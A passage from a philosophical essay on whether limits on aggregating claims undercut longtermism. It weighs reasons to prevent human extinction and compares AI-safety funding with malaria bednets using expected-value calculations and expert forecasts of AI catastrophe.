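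Extinction might also come about without any agreement. Most people might not want children, while a few are distressed by the prospect of a world without young people. The few can have children themselves, but they can hardly demand that others do so for their sake, because bearing and raising an unwanted child is a very heavy burden. Humanity might then die out through choices that wronged nobody, even though some people would be deeply saddened.

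### Lives that need successors

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives reasons to take psychological trauma more seriously, even though it may seem minor next to death. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after you die. How would knowing this affect your life now?

In the doomsday case, people who outlive you die early, perhaps including your children. To exclude such deaths, Scheffler turns to a situation from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early as a result, but there will be no later generations.

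Scheffler conjectures that in either case many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher may see little point in work that won't produce a treatment for decades. People might write fewer novels and histories, and even pleasures that have nothing to do with the future might lose some of their appeal. Yet we know that everyone now alive will be dead in a little over a century, and we carry on happily. Scheffler concludes that in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

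Scheffler is guessing how people would react, and they might adapt better than he expects. If he is right, though, extinction would impose a serious burden on people alive today even if it killed none of them, and contractualists can count that burden as a claim.

The claim depends very little on how many future lives are lost. The cancer researcher wants there to be patients in fifty or a hundred years, and gains nothing if the expected number of future people rises from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴. Most of our projects need successors only for a while, which also helps answer the objection that they must already be pointless because humanity will die out one day anyway.

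It is less clear whether someone has this claim if they never learn what is coming. If humanity died out without warning, nobody would have time to despair. One could reply that the researcher wanted to cure people, not just to believe that the work would cure them, so the project fails even if the researcher never finds out. This reply is plausible if a person's wellbeing depends partly on whether their projects succeed, but not if it depends only on their experiences.

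In either case, the claim becomes very small when we discount it for probability. Suppose losing the point of one's work counts for 30, compared with 100 for death. If an act lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, each person has a claim of 0.000001 based on the risk of death and 0.0000003 based on their work. Scheffler's point makes each living person's claim somewhat stronger, but it is still far weaker than the claim of a patient who will certainly die without treatment.

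### Humanity as something worth keeping

Scheffler also appeals to our attachment to humanity, which *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) describes as an attachment to a culturally and historically defined way of life. Valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. But if this attachment were the whole explanation, people who did not feel it would have no reason of this kind to mind extinction.

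Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that we should ensure humanity's survival because humanity has "final" value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and sustaining it is the appropriate response to this value. He contrasts this with the view that we should ensure our survival in order to maximise the number of happy lives. Someone who values the tiger species for its own sake wants it to survive, but doesn't want there to be as many tigers as possible.

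Frick's second answer suits people who accept the Intuition of Neutrality, on which adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. He also discusses John Broome's objection that this intuition is "greedy". Consider three outcomes:

| Outcome | Ann's wellbeing | Bob's wellbeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | Bob never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 5 |

If adding Bob is neutral, A is not better than B. But C is better than B, because Bob gains much more than Ann loses. If A were better than C, it would also have to be better than B, which it is not. So A is not better than C, even though C is worse for Ann and the only other difference is that Bob has been added. Adding Bob was supposed to be neutral, but it has cancelled out Ann's loss.

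People who limit aggregation only in deciding what we ought to do can largely avoid this problem. Ann has a complaint against C, but Bob has none against A, because he never exists in A. Broome's objection is a greater threat to people who apply the Intuition of Neutrality to the value of outcomes.

We also need to know what "humanity" means. Frick imagines a world in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species survives, but much of what seems valuable about it is gone without a sense of history, cultural traditions or relationships between parents and children. In *‘Humanity’* (2024), Finneron-Burns infers that Frick means more by "humanity" than a collection of human beings, and that the term probably includes our connections to people before and after us.

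This affects which disasters are worst. If our distant descendants belonged to a different species but still read our books and remembered our history, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct but humanity in Frick's sense might not be. If instead the 80 million survivors of Parfit's first war lost all knowledge of the past, the species would survive without much of what Frick values. Torres warns that different meanings of "human extinction" can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best.

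Frick's reason doesn't depend on anybody's claim, so it counts even against a voluntary extinction that nobody minds. It also doesn't increase in proportion to the number of future people. A larger population might make humanity a little more valuable, just as more paintings might make a museum better, but the main thing is that humanity continues.

Fanciullo argues in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024) against views that add the final value of humanity to the welfare of future people, because the two will inevitably conflict and there is no good way to resolve this. Suppose humanity could survive only in conditions that made most lives not worth living. If humanity's final value took priority, we would be creating miserable people for the sake of the species. But if welfare always took priority, it would be unclear what final value added.

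Fanciullo would rather explain our reasons by welfare alone. Someone who won't add up lost lives can't do that, but they can answer the example. The miserable people would exist and could complain, and a contractualist gives claims like theirs priority over impersonal values. Final value would still be a reason for humanity to carry on when nobody has a serious complaint against doing so. This reply makes the view more consistent, but it also makes final value harder to use as a reason to leave someone in desperate need.

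### What the dead could complain of

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that even if everybody alive agreed to let humanity die out, doing so would wrong our forebears. Many of them gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is Liver Transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger named Jeff, although this shortens Michael's own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting such a great sacrifice. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that we can wrong past people in the same way if those people made sacrifices beyond the call of duty and reasonably thought that these would enable others to achieve a greater good.

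Finneron-Burns questioned this argument in 2021, and Kaczmarek and Beard replied in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* One objection is that we can't betray the trust of people we have no agreement with. If you give your neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will pay for their children's education, and they buy a new kitchen instead, they betray no trust, according to Finneron-Burns. Kaczmarek and Beard think they do, though perhaps justifiably, because giving up the kitchen might be too much to ask. On their view, what matters is the reasons that the donor's sacrifice creates, not the donor's wishes.

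Another objection is that it's hard to say when a sacrifice becomes worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that this is a matter of degree, so they need no cutoff. In their view, whether we have an obligation depends on how much difference we would make, how much we would have to sacrifice, and how well the obligation fits with burdens we are disposed to accept anyway.

Finneron-Burns also accuses Kaczmarek and Beard of assuming that it benefits people to be created. They admit the assumption but deny that it begs the question. They think existence can be good for you without being better for you than never existing. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why we are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, who disobeyed orders during a false alarm and helped prevent a nuclear war. Many of us would never have been born if the war had happened, so we can't say that he left us better off. But Kaczmarek and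 Beard don't argue that possible people have a claim to this benefit; in their view, only the people who made the sacrifices have a complaint.

The comparison with Michael seems to exaggerate the strength of that complaint. His ten years gave Jeff four months, most of which Jeff spent destroying the gift. But a soldier who died fighting the Nazis has already helped several generations to live in freedom. If humanity died out now, the benefits would end sooner than the soldier might have hoped, but the sacrifice would not have been a waste. Sacrifices made for people in the distant future fit the analogy better, but they are much rarer.

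This account depends partly on how many future lives are lost, because a sacrifice presumably becomes more worthwhile as it benefits more people. Astronomical numbers of future people might therefore affect what we should do by strengthening the complaints of the dead. But Kaczmarek and Beard limit what the dead can ask. No one can oblige another person to make a greater sacrifice than they made themselves, and our obligations to the past should be broadly in line with our own long-term interests if they are to decide what we do. Someone who gave up ten years of life for posterity could not ask a child with malaria to give up sixty. That limit does not exclude a soldier who died, but it would be odd for the soldier to object that we had saved the child instead of making an already worthwhile death more worthwhile.

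The same limits apply to voluntary extinction. Even if our ancestors have a complaint, it probably isn't strong enough to require anyone to have children they don't want. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that an act can be wrong in one respect but permissible overall, so they can say that a unanimous decision to die out would wrong our ancestors without claiming that everyone must prevent it whatever the sacrifice.

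### Business that humanity hasn't finished

Knutzen has doubts about obligations to the dead and offers a different reason for humanity to continue. Parfit noted that some people would say extinction would be bad because it would end what Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", namely the sciences, the arts and moral progress. The highest achievements in these areas would probably come in future generations. Knutzen develops a version of this idea, arguing that extinction would be bad because it would interrupt valuable projects humanity has already begun.

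The main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Each generation can get closer to that goal by building on earlier work. Knutzen compares this to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which early runners share in the victory even though they don't live to see it. Art has no obvious goal that would complete it. It may be good for people to go on making art, but science also has what Knutzen calls progress-value, the value of completing a worthwhile project or getting closer to completing it.

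Knutzen doesn't think moral goals can explain why humanity should continue. We ought to make sure nobody goes hungry, but this is a reason to feed whoever exists, not a reason for there to be more people. By contrast, finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason to keep going. Knutzen accepts that feeding people may be more important than sending another probe into space, so the reasons to want a future are not necessarily the most urgent ones.

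For someone who cares about completing a project that takes many generations, the number of future people matters only indirectly. If we care about total welfare, we should prefer one enormous generation to a trillion smaller ones whenever the total is higher, but a single generation couldn't complete such a project. And if a million scientists can complete physics, having a billion do it doesn't make the achievement a thousand times more valuable.

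Progress-value is also limited because a project can be finished. On Knutzen's account, if humanity one day completed everything worth completing, nothing would be bad about its extinction. Knutzen admits this, and offers the account as one of several reasons to avoid extinction.

These reasons are impersonal, since nobody in particular has to carry on the work or even find it meaningful. This raises the worry that progress might be pointless if it didn't make anyone better off. Knutzen agrees that it would be pointless for people to hold lights in a beautiful pattern visible only from space, where there is nobody to see it. But Knutzen thinks science is different because people take part in it for the sake of a genuine good and can find meaning in doing so. That seems right about science, though it doesn't settle how much the progress is worth. Knutzen leaves that open, and allows that welfare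 might almost always outweigh it.

Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, replies that if a meaningful history is like a meaningful life, our reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from those Knutzen gives. On the philosopher Susan Wolf's influential account, meaning comes from active engagement in projects of worth, which don't need an end point. Her examples of people with meaningful lives include Mother Teresa, Cézanne and Einstein. Masny concludes that reasons based on meaning resemble the welfare-based reasons Knutzen wanted to avoid.

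If Masny is right, the size of the future might matter more than Knutzen suggests, since there is no obvious limit to how much people can do for each other. But Wolf also thinks that once your life is meaningful enough, you may have no self-interested reason to want more meaning. If the same is true of humanity, its history could be meaningful enough without lasting as long or including as many people as possible.

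### How much these reasons can demand

To separate these reasons from the claims of people alive today, suppose that everyone now alive will have a full and contented life whether or not anyone comes after them. The existence of a next generation depends on a single vault of frozen eggs and sperm, which is about to catch fire. A man is also trapped in a burning house, and the only fire engine can't reach both.

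On Finneron-Burns's view, we should save the man, since nobody else has a claim. Frick and Knutzen give us reasons to save the vault, but don't tell us whether those reasons outweigh his life. Most of us would save a stranger before a painting, however great, but humanity as a whole might be different. Someone who would save the vault must think that an impersonal value can sometimes outweigh a person's claim. They don't have to think that future lives add up, and could make the same choice whether the vault would lead to 10¹⁴ people or 10²⁴.

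We can usually reduce the risk of extinction only slightly. It isn't obvious how an anti-aggregationist should treat a small chance of preserving something of impersonal value, because there is nobody whose claim we could discount. The simplest approach is to multiply the value by the probability. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI safety imply that spending $100 on it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one in a trillion. The following table treats that catastrophe as extinction and leaves out the lives of people alive today.

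| Value of humanity's survival | Expected value of $100 spent on AI safety |
| --- | --- |
| Equivalent to 1 billion lives | 0.001 lives |
| Equivalent to 8 billion lives | 0.008 lives |
| Equivalent to 100 billion lives | 0.1 lives |
| Equivalent to 10¹⁴ lives | 100 lives |

The same $100 spent on bednets saves about 0.025 lives. So even if the end of humanity were as great a loss as the deaths of eight billion people, over and above the deaths themselves, that loss alone would not make AI safety the better use of the money. If the risk of catastrophe were ten times as high as Greaves and MacAskill assume, AI safety would do about three times as well as bednets. That would be a good reason to support it, but the advantage would be far smaller than the 4,000 to one that comes from counting 10¹⁴ future lives.

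None of this makes it less wrong to cause extinction deliberately. Someone who releases a virus that is certain to kill everyone can't discount the harm as improbable, and each of the eight billion people killed has the strongest possible complaint.

The table doesn't show which row is right. Someone who thinks humanity has final value could consistently hold that it is worth more than any number of lives. They would then have to spend money on the tiniest reduction in the risk of extinction before saving anyone from malaria, which is even more demanding than longtermism. According to a review of Toby Ord's work in The New York Review of Books, Ord doesn't fully explain why humanity's disappearance should matter to people alive now, and so leaves it unclear how much they should sacrifice to prevent it. Frick offers a reason why it should matter, but someone who accepts that reason still has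 to decide what humanity's survival is worth compared with the life of a child who needs a bednet.

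## How this objection differs from person-affecting, discounting and empirical ones

People may prefer to buy the bednet because they think that never being born is no loss to anyone, that wellbeing in the distant future matters less, that we should ignore tiny chances, or that longtermists exaggerate what we can achieve. None of these is an objection to adding up harms and benefits across people. An anti-aggregationist still objects to letting the man die in Late Train, where everyone involved is alive now, the harms will happen today, and nobody has to estimate a small probability or the size of the future.

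The objections are easy to confuse because they often favour the same option. We can distinguish them by changing the features of a case and seeing which objectors then favour a different option.

### Five cases

Suppose we can either treat 100 patients who will otherwise die this week or spend the money on protecting other people. In the first version of the case, the other people are the million future victims of the underground gas store, who will exist whatever we do.

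The table compares limited aggregation with a person-affecting view and pure time discounting, neither of which limits the adding up of harms across people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The discount rate is 1% a year. A death counts for 100 and a broken finger for 1.

| What the money would prevent | Limited aggregation | Person-affecting view | Pure time discounting |
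| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A million deaths in 1,000 years | Seal the store: each victim's claim is as strong as a patient's | Seal the store: the leak is worse for each victim | Treat the patients: the million deaths count as about 48 |
| A broken finger for each of the million instead | Treat the patients: a broken finger is not relevant to death | Prevent the injuries: they are worse for a million people and add up to more | Treat the patients: the injuries count for even less than the deaths did |
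| The million deaths, if sealing the store changes who will exist | Seal the store, if people can object to the conditions they live in | Treat the patients: the victims would not otherwise have existed | Treat the patients: the deaths still count as about 48 |
| Humanity's painless end in 1,000 years | Treat the patients, unless people who are never born have claims | Treat the patients: never being born is worse for nobody | Prevent extinction: the lost lives count as about 480,000 |
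| A one-in-10-million risk that everyone dies this year | Treat the patients: each other person's claim is only 0.00001 | Remove the risk: this saves 800 of the living in expectation | Remove the risk: there is no delay to discount for |

The extinction case assumes that the last people live full lives and that, without extinction, 100 million people would have been born each year for a million years.

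No two of these views agree on more than two cases, but only the broken-fingers case tests the limit on adding claims separately from other questions. When sealing the store changes who will exist, or when humanity ends painlessly, a limited aggregationist first has to decide who can have a claim. Whether we should remove the one-in-10-million risk depends on how we discount claims for probability. Under Francis's rule, the claims of eight billion people would total 80,000, against 10,000 for the patients, so we should remove it.

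### When nobody is worse off

A person-affecting view resembles the contractualist's personal-reasons restriction, but the view concerns how good outcomes are, while the restriction concerns what people can object to. A person-affecting view also sets no limit on adding up small harms to different people. Someone who holds it can let the man die in Late Train, since being late is worse for every passenger and those harms can be added together.

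On person-affecting views, if we know that particular people will exist in 1,000 years, their losses count in full, so these views do not always favour the present. They conflict with longtermism because most acts that shape the far future also change who lives in it, which gives rise to the non-identity problem.

Some newer versions give future people more protection. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, proposes that suffering in a life gives us a reason not to create it that can make creating it wrong, while happiness only helps to make creating it permissible. If the gas made its victims suffer before they died, then on Pummer's view we would have a reason to seal the store even if those people would not otherwise have existed. We would still have no duty to prevent a painless extinction for the sake of the happy lives it would rule out. Wilkinson also cites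 work by Teruji Thomas showing that several theories that uphold the procreation asymmetry lead to longtermism, so even someone who sees no need to create happy people can't assume that the far future is unimportant.

### Giving later lives less weight

At a discount rate of *d* a year, wellbeing *t* years from now counts for 1/(1 + *d*)ᵗ as much as wellbeing today. At 1%, wellbeing in 1,000 years counts for about 1/21,000 as much. At 0.1%, it counts for about 37% as much, so the deaths of the million gas victims easily outweigh those of the 100 patients.

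The discount rate matters just as much for the longtermist's totals. If the 10¹⁴ future lives of the restricted estimate are spread evenly over a million years, they count as about 100 billion lives at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, and about 10 billion at 1%. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety is then worth 0.1 lives at the lower rate and 0.01 at the higher. The same amount spent on bednets is worth 0.025 lives, so AI safety does more good only at the lower rate.

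It is hard to justify either rate in a way that doesn't seem arbitrary. At a discount rate of 1% a year, someone living 1,000 years ago should have prevented one death in their own time rather than 20,000 deaths today. Few people today would accept that as a reason for letting them die.

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that being close in time strengthens some duties, including the duty to save people, while acknowledging that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss such views. The argument is about duties, so Lloyd could accept that a death in 1,000 years is just as bad as a death today. An anti-aggregationist who is neutral about time would still reject Lloyd's view, because it gives a future gas victim a weaker claim than a present patient who stands to lose just as much.

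### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Someone might refuse to fund work on extinction because they ignore very small probabilities. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) examines ignoring them as a rule for practical decision-making. The rule can apply even when only one person has a claim at stake. Suppose a stranger offers you a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion extra years of happy life in return for one of your fingers. The expected gain is 1,000 years, but you might sensibly refuse.

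According to an Effective Altruism Forum summary of Kosonen's work, the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old will die on a given day. Condorcet's threshold was one in 144,768. The 0.05% chance that the volcano will erupt and kill ten million people is above both thresholds, so we should take it seriously on either one. But under the usual anti-aggregationist rules, we should treat Donald instead.

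The two views also differ when the outcome is certain. Suppose we can save either one known patient or a million strangers picked at random. The ex ante rule still favours the patient, but ignoring tiny probabilities gives us no reason to choose the patient, since a million people would definitely live if we saved the strangers.

In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen argues that one can ignore tiny probabilities and remain a longtermist. The chance of extinction this century seems to be above any reasonable threshold. On Kosonen's figures, which are close to Greaves and MacAskill's, AI safety would do better than bednets even if humanity lasted only 265 years at a population of 11 billion.

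The harder problem is that a donor has almost no chance of making the difference. Kosonen estimates that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000, which passes Condorcet's threshold but not Buffon's. The reduction from a $100 donation passes neither. Kosonen replies with a case in which an asteroid is approaching and we have many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. If we dismissed each defence in turn, we would launch none, even though launching them all would almost certainly save us.

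A commenter on the summary objects that we can't choose what other people do, so it is unclear why a donor who cares only about wellbeing should look at what everyone could achieve together. This objection to Kosonen's reply seems fair when the defences belong to different people, but not when one government controls them all. Curran's appeal to programmes faces much the same difficulty when an official controls only one project.

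### Thorstad's case against the estimates

David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that we should add up everyone's wellbeing and maximise the expected total, but denies that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. Thorstad's main argument, in *High risk, low reward*, is that a dangerous future is probably short.

Suppose that each century of human life has a value of *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

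*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*

If each century of human life has value *v* and carries a constant extinction risk *r*, the expected value of the future beyond this century, provided we survive it, is *v*/*r*. With a risk of 20% per century, that is the value of five centuries. If we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk, the chance of survival rises by *fr*, so the expected gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. The level of risk cancels out. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one extra century of human life, because the same danger would return in the next.

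At ten billion lives per century, five centuries contain 50 billion lives rather than 10¹⁴. Lowering this century's risk by one in 100 million is then equivalent to saving 500 people, not a million. If we keep Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.05 lives in expectation, which is only twice as many as $100 spent on bednets saves, instead of 4,000 times as many.

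The figure depends heavily on how much of the risk comes from AI. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, a tiny part of a 20% risk. If AI accounted for half of the 20%, and $1 billion still removed a hundredth of the AI risk, $100 would save five lives, 200 times as many as the same money spent on bednets.

Thorstad's conclusion also depends on the risk staying high. Some longtermists think we live in a "time of perils", after which existential risk will fall very low. If the danger lasts two centuries at 20% each and then drops to 0.1% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only 0.4 centuries, because we would probably die out before reaching safety.

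Thorstad considers whether greater wisdom, economic growth or space settlement would soon end the danger, and finds the arguments inconclusive. Space settlement, for example, would protect us from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence that could follow us to Mars. Thorstad sets aside the suggestion that AI itself could end the time of perils. This is a significant gap, because AI safety is the strongest of Greaves and MacAskill's examples.

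*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) examines particular estimates. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cut biological extinction risk by 1%, at a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life in one of their models. Thorstad adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes and assumes the spending affects only this century. The cost per year of life then rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

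Thorstad also questions the assumption that the population will stay near ten billion. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion lives at stake, $100 spent on AI safety would save about 0.03 lives, roughly as many as $100 spent on bednets. But projections of birth rates over many centuries are very uncertain, and a small chance that the trend reverses could account for most of the expected number of future people.

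*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* similarly argues that the expected number of future lives is enormous unless we are almost certain that humanity will never reduce the risk to nearly zero. Even if we are 99% confident that it won't, the remaining 1% chance of reaching 10¹⁴ lives contributes a trillion expected lives, 20 times the 50 billion in the simple model. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad concedes that on many assumptions even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils restores astronomical value. The empirical argument can therefore lower the estimates a great deal, but only for someone who makes very confident predictions about the distant future.

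### Wilkinson's great present and great future

Wilkinson argues against critics who think they can dismiss longtermism without examining facts like these. Such critics have to deny what Wilkinson calls In-Principle Longtermism, the claim that there is at least one possible choice in which a guaranteed benefit to everyone alive is worse than a chance of at most one in 1,000 of a better future for an entirely different set of future people. The claim is weak, since it leaves open whether we ever face such a choice.

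Wilkinson begins without risk, by comparing a great present and an okay future with an okay present and a great future. Here is an example in which a great life has a wellbeing of 100 and an okay life has a wellbeing of 50:

| | Great present, okay future | Okay present, great future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present people | 10 at 100 | 10 at 50 |
| Future people | 1,000 at 50 | 2,000 different people at 100 |
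| Total wellbeing | 51,000 | 200,500 |
| Average wellbeing | 50.5 | 99.8 |
| Variance (a measure of inequality) | 24.5 | 12.4 |

The great future has a higher total, a higher average and less inequality than the great present. According to Average-Total-Equality Dominance, any outcome that does better in all three respects is better overall. So anyone who denies that a great future can ever be better than a great present must reject this principle. Wilkinson admits that some theories reject it, including certain person-affecting views.

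The example does little to challenge limits on aggregation, because each person's life differs from an okay one by the same 50 points. A limited aggregationist who accepts that future people have claims can prefer the great future. The principle is harder for an *axiological* anti-aggregationist to accept in other cases. Suppose one person falls from 200 to 100 so that 10,000 others can rise from 99.98 to 100. The total and the average go up and inequality disappears, so the principle favours the change, even though one person loses a great deal and the others each gain very little.

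Another of Wilkinson's results concerns both adding and risk. It starts from the principle that events we can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt, shouldn't change which of our options is better. Wilkinson adds two other principles, that it makes no difference which people have which lives, and that an outcome containing only one person is better if that person is better off. Together, the three principles imply that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the lives in it.

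To bring in risk, Wilkinson adds the principle that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose the same highly uncertain amount of value, somewhere far away, is added to both options. If there are at least 1,001 future people for each present person, and the distant value is uncertain enough, a one-in-1,000 gamble on the great future becomes more likely than the certain great present to reach any given level of value. The gamble is then better, and since events elsewhere shouldn't affect which option is better, it must also be better without them.

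This doesn't quite rule out limits on adding value. Wilkinson's proof allows sums in which no amount of one good equals a single unit of another, so someone could accept the proof and still think that no number of passengers arriving late is as bad as one death. But that would not help them resist prioritising the great future, where each future person gains as much as a present person loses.

Wilkinson's target is a claim about value, not about what we ought to do. A purely deontic anti-aggregationist can therefore accept all the results. They can agree that the gamble on the great future is better and still hold that we must help present people because their claims are stronger.

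### Which objections work together

Thorstad thinks critics too often look for a single objection that defeats longtermism, and recommends "shedding zeroes" from the estimates by combining several objections. This suits a pluralist such as Frick, who thinks a much larger total good can outweigh the strongest individual claim. A pluralist can hardly ignore the difference if AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bednets, but can keep buying bednets if it does only twice as much, since Frick would still rescue Jones from the mineshaft at that ratio.

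The lower estimate makes no difference to someone who thinks such weak claims are irrelevant, because they already disregard the total. If the estimate falls below the one for bednets, the limit on adding claims together makes no difference either, since even a full aggregationist will buy bednets.

Pure time discounting and background risk overlap in a similar way. Discounting at 1% a year reduces the 10¹⁴ future lives to about 10 billion. Adding a 20% risk of extinction per century lowers that only to about 8 billion, because discounting has already removed most of the later lives that the risk threatens. *High risk, low reward* suggests that some critics could therefore drop the discounting and rely on the risk alone, so they wouldn't have to say that later people matter less.

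Discounting has a far more drastic effect when combined with limited aggregation. At a discount rate of 1% a year, each gas victim's claim falls from 100 to about 0.005. If a claim that weak is irrelevant to a patient's claim, no number of deaths in 1,000 years could outweigh one death this week. Neither view implies this alone. A discounter who aggregates without limit will save the future people if there are enough of them, and a limited aggregationist who is neutral about time will save two future people over one patient now.

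Person-affecting views and limits on aggregation complement each other. A person-affecting view doesn't count the loss of people who would never be born, but it still allows us to add up tiny reductions in risk across eight billion living people. The usual anti-aggregationist rules forbid that addition but don't settle whether the unborn have claims. Someone who accepts both has little reason, apart from the impersonal value of humanity, to spend money on a minute reduction in extinction risk while patients are dying.

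Thorstad's argument fits less well with limits on aggregation if its pessimism about extinction risk is correct. A high risk shortens the expected future, which lowers the total value at stake. But if we can remove a given fraction of that risk, a higher risk also means we can do more for each person alive today, which strengthens their claims.

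## How strong a claim living people have to protection from AI catastrophe

If a higher risk of extinction strengthens the claims of people alive today, work on AI safety might be justified without appealing to future generations. The roughly eight billion people alive now do not raise the non-identity problem, and almost all of them would lose a great deal by dying. An anti-aggregationist can recognise all their claims, but still has to ask how much difference we can make to any one person. That depends partly on how likely an AI catastrophe is, because we cannot reduce a risk by more than its current size.

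### What forecasters expect

The most useful recent figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The experts answered separately for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

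| Catastrophe by | Median forecast, slow progress | Median forecast, rapid progress | One person's risk of death, rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.1% to 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 0.5% to 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 1% to 10% |

The last column is a calculation rather than a forecast. The lower figure assumes that the catastrophe kills 10% of people, and the higher figure assumes that it kills everyone. The 2050 row is the most relevant because most people alive today will have died of other causes by 2100.

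Other surveys ask about outcomes that tell us less about anyone's claim to protection. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that researchers answered four versions of the question, with a median of 10% on one and 5% overall. But people can be disempowered without dying, and the 2023 question set no date, so the estimates could include a catastrophe in 300 years, which would kill nobody who is alive now.

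*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things carry on as usual. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a financial loss might kill nobody. A million deaths is one person in 8,000, so a 10% chance of that many deaths gives the average person only a 1 in 80,000 chance of dying.

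Some researchers give much higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

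Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. This is a fair warning against reading too much precision into them or into the expert panel's forecasts. But anyone who discounts claims by the probability of harm needs some estimate of it, and ignoring the risk amounts to setting that probability at zero.

Collecting more estimates doesn't always help, either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 AI models about this risk, and 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their agreement is weak evidence because models trained on much the same text don't produce independent estimates.

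### A million dollars for AI safety or for malaria nets

Suppose a $1 million grant for AI safety would lower everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10 million. It would save 800 lives in expectation. The same sum would buy malaria nets for 360,000 people and save about 200 of them, at $5,000 a life. The nets would lower each recipient's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800 on average.

These figures are stipulated, and the one for the grant makes it ten times as effective as Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions imply. On their assumptions, $1 million would save only 80 of the people now alive, so even a full aggregationist who ignored future people would buy the nets.

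With the generous figure, a full aggregationist funds the grant, because 800 is more than 200. Ex ante, however, each person's claim to the grant has a strength of 0.00001, while the average recipient's claim to a net has a strength of 0.056, more than 5,000 times as strong. In expectation, the grant gives somebody with 40 years left about two extra minutes of life, while a net gives a child with 60 years left about twelve extra days.

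The nets are also the better choice ex post, because they will almost certainly save about 200 people, whoever they turn out to be, while the grant will almost certainly save nobody.

A limited aggregationist has to decide whether such a weak claim to the grant is relevant. Curran's Sacrifice Test suggests it isn't, because you would surely have to accept a 1-in-10-million risk of death to spare a stranger a 1-in-1,800 risk. Driving across town to deliver the net might well be as dangerous. Francis's rule supports the grant instead, because it always counts small risks of death against larger ones.

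The average also understates the strongest claim to a net, because malaria mostly kills young children. If children under five are a sixth of the recipients and four-fifths of the lives saved, the nets save 160 of 60,000 children, so the strongest claim is based on a 1 in 375 chance of being saved.

Rethink Priorities concedes that AI safety could beat bednets ex ante, but this requires both a high risk and efforts that remove a large enough share of it. If the risk is 5% and our efforts remove one part in 10,000 of it, each person's chance of survival rises by 1 in 200,000, and the average claim to a bednet is still more than 100 times as strong.

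### Cutting the risk from 5% to 4.5%

A government may be able to reduce the risk by much more than a donor can. Suppose a policy would cut everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4.5%. Each person's claim to the policy is then a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, or 1 in 200. That is nine times as strong as the average claim to a bednet, and nearly twice as strong as a young child's. Someone who compares ex ante claims one at a time would then have to prefer AI safety, even without counting future people or adding claims together.

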